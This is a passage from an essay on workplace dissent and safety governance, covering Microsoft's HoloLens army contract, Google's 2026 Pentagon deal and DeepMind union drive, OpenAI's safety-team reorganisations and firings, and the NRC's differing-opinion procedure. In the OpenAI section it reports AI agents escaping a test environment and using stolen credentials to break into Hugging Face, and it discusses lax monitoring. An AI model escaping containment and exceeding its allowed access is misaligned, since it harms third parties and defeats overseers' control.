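A month later the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that adds digital images to what the wearer sees, for training and combat. The contract listed "increased lethality" among its aims. In February 2019 a small group of employees wrote to Smith and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asking them to cancel the contract. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* printed the full letter, which more than 50 people had signed by then. The organisers counted more than 250 signatures a few days later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responds to Army HoloLens contract backlash* (2019). Microsoft had over 130,000 staff, so the signatories were a much smaller share of its workforce than the 5 per cent of Google employees who had signed the Maven petition.

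Besides cancellation, the employees wanted Microsoft to stop developing any weapons and to publish a policy saying so. They also asked for an outside ethics board with the power to enforce the policy. Microsoft already had an internal review process for AI ethics, called AETHER, but the employees said staff could not see how it worked and that it had failed to prevent weapons development.

The letter's signatories also responded to Smith's offer, pointing out that employees cannot move away from a use they have not heard about. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the army contract existed, thinking it would help people design buildings, learn surgery or play the piano. Transferring them in 2019 would not remove their work from the headset.

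Better disclosure would only partly solve this problem. Microsoft could have told engineers about military plans as soon as it had any, but not about a contract that nobody had yet proposed. The employees' request for a published policy made more sense here, because with a rule against weapons work, engineers would have known in advance which uses of their work the company would refuse.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company appreciated feedback and had "many avenues for employee voices to be heard". Nadella told CNN that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms, as GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella defends controversial $480M HoloLens U.S. Army contract* reported. He added that the company had been "very transparent" about the decision and would keep talking to employees,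 according to TechRadar's *Satya Nadella defends Microsoft's Pentagon contract* (2019).

Nadella came close to resolving the demand to cancel the contract, since he rejected it publicly and gave a reason. The reason was serious, because if a few hundred engineers could stop a sale to an elected government's army, they would have a veto that no voter had given them. But his argument was about whether Microsoft should sell to the army, and it did not help an engineer who had wanted a say before doing the work.

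### The Pentagon agreement at Google

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Critics said this could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic was challenging the designation in court.

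Alex Turner, who worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he describes raising the matter over lunch with Jeff Dean, the executive who had argued with Jack Poulson about Dragonfly in 2018. Turner had also used his own time to write a proposal for limits and oversight in government AI contracts, and experts in military and surveillance law had reviewed it. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, nobody evaluated his proposal, and the company then quietly signed the deal.

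This account comes from one participant who lost the argument, and Google's leaders may have considered the same points without telling him. Turner anticipates the counterargument that the Pentagon would have refused his terms anyway, which is plausible given how it treated Anthropic. But if he is right that nobody evaluated the proposal, Google never resolved his objection, and moving him to another team would not have resolved it.

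### The union's demands

In early May, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. CWU members at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour, but the whole staff was not balloted, so the figure is weak evidence of what non-members wanted. The request covered at least 1,000 people, and Computer Weekly reported that Google had ten working days to accept it or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated talks.

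The staff behind the bid wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also asked it to restore its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Google had removed that commitment from its website in February 2025. Their other two demands were an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

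This right would be much stronger than Smith's offer, because employees could refuse work without first finding a vacancy. But since the right would be based on moral grounds, someone would have to decide which grounds count, unless Google took each employee's word for it. Microsoft did not have this problem because it let people move for any reason.

In a letter of 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body, to force recognition. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition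 Talks* (2026) and expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot.

Even if Google were forced to recognise a union, it might not have to discuss the right to refuse military work. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that Google described the request it turned down as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". The *Employment Relations Act 1999* and the UK government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* list the same three subjects for unions that win recognition through the legal process. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), employees said Google was now arguing that they could not negotiate over which contracts or technologies they worked on.

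Google appears to be right that the law does not require it to bargain over these questions. But the Act allows the two sides to agree to add other subjects, before or after recognition. A union victory would therefore give staff a formal way to ask for an opt-out, though Google could refuse.

By 1 December 2026 the ballot had not taken place. Steinhorn reported that a simple majority of those voting would give the union the right to negotiate for 1,200 staff, and that organisers hoped more than half the office would take part. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google had meanwhile let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. This access does not give Prospect the power to bargain for staff.

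### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had been part of the union effort, resigned in October 2026. She had joined in 2023 and first worked on AI for routing power through electrical grids. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. This in effect let her opt out, but only until her leave ran out.

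A formal opt-out would probably not have kept Liguori from resigning. She told Biddle she could not bear to stay with an employer whose technology would contribute to killing, and a transfer to a civilian team would have left her at the same company. In her resignation letter, she also objected to the race to build general-purpose AI, including for civilian uses.

Liguori also made public a clause in her contract that barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reported that the company was now looking to amend such clauses retroactively. These clauses matter for opt-outs because they may keep colleagues and the public from ever learning why someone left a project.

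### Why offer an opt-out?

The simplest argument for an opt-out is that people should not have to choose between their conscience and their salary. An engineer who thinks a weapon is wrong may have children, a mortgage or a visa that depends on the job. Resigning is much harder for that person than for a well-known researcher with several offers. Moving to a competitor may not help either, because most of the leading AI companies have signed similar military contracts.

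Employers also have a selfish reason to offer an opt-out. DeepMind staff told Steinhorn that researchers like them were hard to replace and that the company worried about losing them. Nolan's sources were less confident about their bargaining power, which they said layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened. Both groups had an interest in how much bargaining power staff appeared to have, but their accounts are compatible, since a specialist in London could be hard to replace even while the average software engineer had become easier to replace. A company gives up little by offering an opt-out if it keeps a few such specialists who would otherwise resign.

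Letting people decline a military project at the start can also show managers who is willing to work on it. A manager who assigns people without asking may find out about their objections only when someone works slowly or quits shortly before a deadline. The company also learns how many people are unwilling, if somebody counts the refusals and reports the number to the people who approved the project. Microsoft could not have got that count from its internal job market, because people who moved did not have to say why.

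An opt-out also does not conflict with Nadella's argument about elected governments, because one engineer's refusal withholds nothing from the army if a colleague is willing to do the work.

### Fewer doubters on the project

An opt-out is a problem for anyone who wants to stop the work, because it lets the company respect the objector's choice and continue the project with staff who are, on average, more comfortable with it. It can also make a refusal a routine vacancy for the company to fill. The nine engineers who refused to build Google's air gap had influence partly because the company had not already arranged to replace them.

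An invented example shows how much the membership of a team can change. Suppose 20 people work on a military AI system and 8 of them object to it. Before each release, the company draws three team members at random to review the system. The chance that the panel includes at least one objector is one minus the chance of drawing three willing people in a row:

1 − (12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18) = 0.81

Now six of the eight objectors use an opt-out, and willing staff take their places. Only two objectors remain among the 20:

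1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18) = 0.28

The chance that the panel includes an objector falls from 81 to 28 per cent, and the chance that objectors form a majority falls almost to zero, even though the company has not punished anyone or interfered with the draw. The table also shows what happens if the company leaves the six posts empty, or fills them but keeps the departed objectors eligible for the panel.

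| People eligible for the panel | Objectors among them | At least one objector drawn | Majority of objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 8 of 20 | 81% | 34% |
| Six objectors replaced | 2 of 20 | 28% | 2% |
| Six objectors leave, posts stay empty | 2 of 14 | 40% | 3% |
| Six replaced but still eligible | 8 of 26 | 69% | 22% |

The model leaves out a lot. Managers usually choose reviewers instead of drawing them at random, and they can choose agreeable ones with or without an opt-out. An objector on the panel may keep quiet, especially after seeing what happened to an earlier one, or may speak and lose the vote. The six who leave may have been the most outspoken, in which case the model underestimates the loss. But the two who stay may work harder to be heard.

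The calculation also counts everyone willing to do military work as having no doubts about the system. An engineer who strongly supports the army may be the first to complain that the software confuses ambulances with trucks, while someone who thinks the system should not exist may be less interested in fixing it. Losing objectors therefore weakens the debate over whether to continue more than it weakens the search for technical faults, though a serious enough fault bears on both.

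Perhaps the most important omission is what the six would have done without an opt-out. If they had stayed and argued, the opt-out deprived the project of their scrutiny. If they had resigned, the panel would have had the same 28 per cent chance of including an objector, and the company would have lost six employees. The case against opt-outs is therefore strongest where people can't easily afford to leave, but so is the argument from conscience for allowing them.

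The last row of the table suggests a compromise in which people who decline to build something can still help review it. They would need continued access to the test results, and someone with authority would have to answer their objections. Companies could probably arrange this for a commercial product, but it would be harder for a classified military system because reviewers would need security clearance and a reason to see the material.

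### One model for every customer

An opt-out works best when military work is separate from a company's other work. A Microsoft engineer could decline to adapt HoloLens headsets for the army and work on a spreadsheet program instead. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google can offer the same system to a hospital, a bank and the Pentagon. A researcher who makes it better at reading long documents or following instructions improves it for all of them, even without joining a military project.

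An opt-out could still cover the people Google needs to install Gemini on classified networks, and any others it may want to adapt the model to military tasks. But most of the people whose work the Pentagon would be using have other jobs, and to avoid contributing at all, they would have to stop improving Gemini itself. The CWU's campaign has included plans for this kind of refusal, called "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work on core products such as Gemini. A company could hardly grant that as a routine individual right, because a large part of its laboratory would be entitled to stop working on its main product.

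How much this matters depends on how close a person's work must be to a use before they share responsibility for it. One view is that general work on a model is too distant from its military uses to trouble anyone. People who make an army's paper or electricity do not usually think of themselves as weapons workers, and a researcher who improves Gemini's grammar is in a similar position. If so, an opt-out limited to military adaptations would protect everyone who needs it. The opposing view is that a general-purpose model may perform many of a military system's tasks, including analysis and planning, so the people who built those abilities contributed far more than a paper supplier does. The HoloLens engineers took something like this view of their own earlier work.

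Researchers on either side also need to know what the model is for, and the Pentagon agreement makes that difficult. "Any lawful purpose" covers uses that nobody has thought of yet, and employees without clearance cannot see what happens on a classified network. The Microsoft employees' complaint in 2019 therefore applies more strongly to Gemini, since the army had published its purpose for HoloLens.

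Google could train a separate military model and staff it with volunteers, but that would be expensive, and a version adapted from Gemini would still contain the work of employees who didn't volunteer. The alternative is to limit what any customer may do with the shared model. Employees cannot set such a limit by declining projects, so the company has to adopt it as a rule, as Google did in 2018 with a commitment it removed in 2025.

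## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: safety teams dissolved and their members moved

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave dedicated safety teams much of the work of recognising when a model is about to cross a limit the company has set. Between May 2024 and August 2026, it repeatedly closed or rearranged those teams. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, who led two of them, stated objections as they left. No objection is on record from the people affected by the other four changes, so it is fair to call those reorganisations.

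| Date | Team or post, and its task | Where the people and work went | OpenAI's explanation | Objection on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment: how to control AI smarter than people | Both leaders resigned; the rest joined other research teams | It was integrating the team with the rest of research | Yes, Leike's |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, head of Preparedness: catastrophic risks from new models | Madry went to research on AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over | Madry would still work on AI safety | None |
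| October 2024 | AGI Readiness: preparing the company and society for far more capable AI | Brundage resigned; economists went to the chief economist, others to various teams | Praised Brundage's plan for independent research | Yes, Brundage's |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment: promoting the company's stated mission | Seven staff went to other teams; the leader became "chief futurist" | Confirmed the moves | None |
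| July 2026 | All safety teams | They now report to a vice president of research and safety | Faster releases had made coordination harder | None |
| July to August 2026 | Preparedness | Senior staff in existing teams took over each subject, by the Financial Times' account | Denies disbanding the team | None from its members |

### Leike's and Brundage's objections

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter on the AI industry. The newsletter also cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power.

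In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Greg Brockman thanked Leike on behalf of himself and the chief executive, Sam Altman. He described the company's overall strategy and cited its record, including calling for international governance of AI and helping to develop tests for catastrophic risks. To resolve Leike's complaint, someone at OpenAI would have had to say how much computing power the team received, and why.

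OpenAI reassigned Leike's colleagues, but Leike himself resigned. Losing both leaders is an ordinary reason to close a team, though OpenAI could have appointed new ones. John Schulman, another cofounder, led alignment work (making AI systems do what people intend) until he left in August for Anthropic, a competitor. A promise of computing power to a named team is hard to enforce once that team no longer exists.

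OpenAI told the media that it was integrating Superalignment with its other research teams. A sceptical reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional asked why anyone should trust the staff who stayed, given their stock options, and noted that the company's defenders were discounting the word of those who had left. Both groups had reasons to slant their accounts, so a figure for the computing power would have been especially useful.

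Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about the risks of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what researchers could publish, which is closer to editorial control than to fear of retaliation. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

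In October 2024, Brundage made a similar complaint, writing that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). His AGI Readiness team had worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. He announced that OpenAI was closing it and moving its staff to other teams. The economists would go to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the others would go.

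The parting was friendly. Altman commented on a draft of Brundage's announcement, and OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models for his future work. Brundage also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about them, OpenAI closed a team that prepared for AGI while its leaders agreed that the company was unprepared. They may have thought other teams could do the work better, but OpenAI did not give this reason in its public statement, which praised Brundage's plans.

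Brundage's responsibilities had been shrinking for years. Meyer writes that Brundage once worked on safety testing methods and current questions of AI governance, but ended up dealing only with future superhuman AI, while OpenAI hired senior policy executives to run the rest. Early employees of growing companies often lose responsibilities this way. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have been the final straw, but Brundage did not comment.

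Tom Cunningham, one of OpenAI's economic researchers, later left, telling colleagues that his team was "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI", according to Windows Central. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. Keeping the economists under Brundage might not have prevented the dispute, since Brundage was already complaining about limits on publication.

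### Reorganisations without a known objection

Madry's team, Preparedness, assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Obsolete notes that this happened days before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety. The letter therefore probably didn't prompt the move, unless OpenAI knew it was coming. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on core safety problems, and reasoning was central to its next models, so the new job was not a minor one.

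The move still worried a former senior employee, who told the newsletter that Madry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This comment does not show that Madry had objected to anything.

His successor, Candela, left the post after about eight months to become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. He seems to have wanted the move, which he announced cheerfully, saying that years in management had taken him away from writing code. But Preparedness had now lost two heads in under a year. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2025 that the preparedness work was already distributed across multiple teams.

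Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become chief futurist. OpenAI confirmed the new assignments. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical description from the company, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

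Mission Alignment had seven people and could hardly have replaced Superalignment, a research team with a claim on a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, though Gizmodo calls the smaller team an apparent successor. Achiam resigned in July, about five months after becoming chief futurist.

A few days later, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, now vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety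 work harder to coordinate.

Gizmodo saw no direct evidence that Chen's explanation was a cover for cutting safety procedures. These reports don't mention any public complaint by Heidecke, who had held the post for two years.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company was streamlining before selling shares to the public.

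OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet added OpenAI's statement the day after publication and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing.

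The two accounts agree on most of the arrangement but differ on whether several specialists with a common boss still make up a team. OpenAI's statement from April 2025 complicates both accounts, because if the work was already spread across the company, there was less of a team to disband or keep in 2026. It would help to know whether anyone still works on preparedness as a whole, with a budget for it and a duty to write a combined assessment of each model. Jain might do this, but as head of safety she has many other responsibilities.

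The report was more damaging because OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Rearranging the staff who assess such risks a few weeks later could have been a bad idea or an attempt to fix what had gone wrong.

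Two employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. As far as is known, neither was a member of Preparedness. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by members of Congress that gives this account, citing The New York Times.

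If the account is accurate, the executives explained why they would not slow down but did not settle whether the monitoring was good enough. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. That result gives the two employees' argument some support, although an attack is easier to catch when the people building the monitor already know about it.

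### What can change without a motive

A safety researcher who moves to a product group gets a new manager, who may decide her pay and promotion. If the group has promised a launch in June, her request for more testing could delay it and make her manager miss a target. This can influence her even if nobody pressures her. Glaese has "safety" in her title, but her post also combines two responsibilities that can conflict, since she has to get research done and judge whether it is safe. Robert Lund at Morton Thiokol faced a harsher form of this conflict when his boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

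Dispersing a safety team also changes how its research is funded. The Superalignment team could cite OpenAI's public promise of computing power and complain that it had not been kept. After a dispersal, researchers who want a thousand chips for a month have to ask a manager who could use the same chips to improve a product. Each refusal may be sensible, but total spending on safety can still fall without anyone deciding to reduce it.

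Delaying a release takes authority as well as evidence. A team's head can attend the launch meeting and ask for another week, while a specialist in one kind of risk may not be invited or may be able to speak only about that risk. But having a separate team does not guarantee more time. By Meyer's account, staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Preparedness team existed at the time and was led by its first head.

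Meyer also reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff, so the disagreements reached a senior executive. In a merged group, a middle manager may settle the same kind of dispute before anyone higher up hears about it.

Constantin's main concern about Preparedness was that no single team would hold the whole picture. A simple example shows why this could be a problem. Suppose the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks each find a 2 per cent chance that a new model will cause a serious incident in their field, and each may approve anything under 3 per cent. All three approve it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident is:

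1 − 0.98³ = 0.059

That is about 6 per cent, twice the limit each leader applied, and nobody has decided that 6 per cent is acceptable. Real risks are much harder to quantify, and they can overlap, which would make the total smaller. The calculation also leaves out dangers that no single subject covers. The Hugging Face attack required hacking skills, which a cyber specialist would test, but it also happened because agents left the environment they were supposed to stay in.

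At OpenAI, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could combine the findings of separate safety specialists. The group is a staff committee that took over all safety governance in early 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. But it can only combine what the specialists send it, and a former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so "siloed" that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Having separate teams had evidently not prevented that confusion either.

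### Closer to the work, or further away

Chen's memo attributed the July merger to the difficulty of coordinating safety work. Another argument for putting safety staff inside research and product teams is that they may have more influence there. A separate team may first see a model when it is nearly finished, when customers are waiting and every change is expensive. Someone who sits with the researchers can object in the first week, when changing the training costs little. At Google, Yonatan Zunger and his reviewers had their own remit and wrote a thorough report on Dragonfly, but executives discussed the project without them.

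Embedding also makes it harder to treat safety as somebody else's job. The best place for a check can change as the technology does, which is Gizmodo's generous reading of OpenAI's constant reorganizing. A procedure that made sense for two releases a year may only get in the way when there is one every month.

Whether embedded staff have more influence depends on what they can do when persuasion fails. If they can send a written objection to someone outside the product group, they may get both early information and a decision from someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Otherwise, the company is relying on their managers' goodwill. A record of the launches that safety staff delayed or changed before and after the merger would be better evidence of their influence than an organisation chart.

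Facebook used a similar argument in an earlier dispute. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, it broke up its Civic Integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and other political harms. Frances Haugen, a former member, told *60 Minutes* in October 2021 that the company had acted as if the danger ended with the election, and she linked the decision to the Capitol riot of January 2021. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, denied that the company had disbanded the team and said it had joined a larger group so that its methods could be used on other problems, such as health misinformation.

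The riot came soon after the change, which is weak evidence that the change contributed to it. But Haugen, whom Facebook kept employed, also said that the breakup was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. She later copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the authorities and the press.

Google moved staff in the other direction in 2026, when it transferred its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which deals with governments and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. If safety staff do gain influence by working close to researchers, Google's team probably lost some. The move could still help with work that depends on outsiders, such as explaining risks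 to regulators.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, without offering them other jobs. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack. Wang helped lead the company's work on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

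On 8 October they published a letter to three bodies with responsibility for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, the staff-run Safety Advisory Group, and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, made three recommendations:

- keep the promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company
- preserve *monitorability*, the ability to spot bad behaviour by examining what a model is doing, including the reasoning it writes down
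- protect open discussion, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three fired researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told ABC News that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has a written Raising Concerns Policy, and a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns.

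The researchers gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said he was told on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department never did. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

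OpenAI has not published the specific violations. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that this work was part of it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports that METR declined to comment.

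Later in the month, Constantin wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Redwood had examined the Hugging Face records alongside METR. An employer has good reason to dislike messages it can't check, especially during a sensitive investigation. But the setting does not show what anyone wrote, and the missing messages might as easily have cleared the researchers as implicated them.

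The parties also disagree about how clear the rules were. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making up its policies for it in real time. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule written for ordinary work while doing what the investigation required. That defence fits Wang's case much less well, since her dispute is about an inbox, so the three dismissals may have different explanations.

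In early 2026 OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They knew the company well, but they had just lost their jobs and no longer saw it from the inside. Investigators at Hanford interviewed the remaining staff, but no comparable investigation has tested the claim at OpenAI. In the summer, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Knowing how many would sign a similar petition now would help show whether they are afraid to speak.

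OpenAI was forced to defend firing the researchers in a way it had not been forced to defend its reorganisations. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and asked for answers by 13 November. When a company breaks up a team but keeps everyone employed, there is no dismissal for anyone to ask it to justify.

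Even after the dismissals, the memo said that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. One of these was to make the rules on outside collaboration clear, yet OpenAI insisted that the policies the researchers had broken were already clear. Both could be true if the rules on confidential information were clear and the rules on working with auditors were not. The public reply came from OpenAI's press account, and the memo came from an unnamed research leader. Neither committed the three bodies that received the letter to making a decision.

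## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Unlike OpenAI with its three dismissed researchers, it promises its staff a decision on their recommendations. An employee who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position can file a *differing professional opinion*, and a senior manager must answer it in writing, with reasons. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a detailed directive. It revised the procedure in March 2026, mainly to speed it up, so details other than the deadlines may also have changed.

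### From filing to appeal

Under the 2023 rules, almost any employee or contractor may file a differing opinion. The main exceptions are the commissioners, staff in confidential or policy-making posts, and lawyers representing the agency in the matter. The opinion must concern a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Staff cannot use the procedure for personal grievances or allegations of misconduct. They can use it to raise the same question again only if they have significant new information.

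The NRC expects filers to talk to managers first. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep a record of them. If they fail, the employee fills in a form that covers:

- the agency's position and the document that contains it
- why the employee disagrees, and how much the issue matters for safety
- what could happen if the agency keeps its position, and what it could do instead
- how urgent and how complex the issue is
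- what expertise the reviewers need and, if the employee wishes, who they should be

An employee who wants to stay unnamed can ask a manager to file the opinion and pass messages back and forth.

A panel, normally of three people, then reviews the opinion. If the filer has provided a list of names, one member comes from it. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and should never be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer agree on a written summary of the issues, and the panel reviews only those issues. It is supposed to ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives.

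The panel can only make recommendations. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. This is a weakness because that person's own staff took the disputed position, but that person can also change it, unlike an independent reviewer with no authority. The written decision must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. If the decision calls for further work, the head of the office sets dates and must tell the filer about any delay.

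The 2023 targets, in business days, were 10 for screening the form, 10 for trying to settle the matter informally, 10 for appointing the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision:

10 + 10 + 10 + 75 + 30 = 135

The schedule allows about six months for an initial decision. Employees, but not contractors, then have 15 business days to appeal, usually to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official. The target for deciding an appeal was another 77 business days, so a fully contested case could take more than ten months even on schedule.

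When the case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file. Managers decide whether to publish it and what to black out. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years, and anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency may withhold parts.

Filing a differing opinion does not suspend the disputed position. Managers are supposed to act if the opinion appears to involve an immediate danger, but otherwise work continues. The filer has to carry out tasks that follow from the final decision, even if they still disagree with it.

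### Refusing to sign a draft

NRC staff can also object before the agency settles on a position. Draft documents circulate among the people who wrote or reviewed them, and each is asked to concur. Since 2006, employees in these roles have been able to file a *non-concurrence*, a formal statement of disagreement with the draft. According to NRC training slides, the aim is to make sure that a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered". Managers can still change the draft at this stage without having to publicly reverse a decision.

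A document can be issued despite a non-concurrence. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) noted that the official responsible for a document could sign it before anyone had finished evaluating the objection, if there was a "compelling reason". Harrison recommended requiring the official to at least coordinate with the head of the office that runs the procedure. An employee whose objection fails at this stage can file a differing professional opinion on the same point after the document is issued.

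Refusing to sign achieves little unless someone has to respond to the refusal. The night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald refused to sign Morton Thiokol's approval, and NASA got a vice president's signature instead.

### After a transfer

The procedure for differing professional opinions offers real protection against the effects of reassignment, because the agency must answer the filer even after the filer changes jobs. Someone who moves from inspecting reactors to teaching keeps the right to a decision and an appeal. Employees can also file after being moved, because the rules don't require them to work on the subject. If the ventilator company had adopted these rules, its engineer could have objected to the two-hour test after her reassignment, and a senior manager would have had to explain in writing why two hours was enough.

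A manager can more easily use a transfer to block a non-concurrence, because only people with a role in the document can file one. An employee who loses that role before the draft circulates cannot object this way. Only current employees can appeal decisions on differing professional opinions, so a filer who changes jobs within the agency can still appeal, but one who resigns or loses their job cannot.

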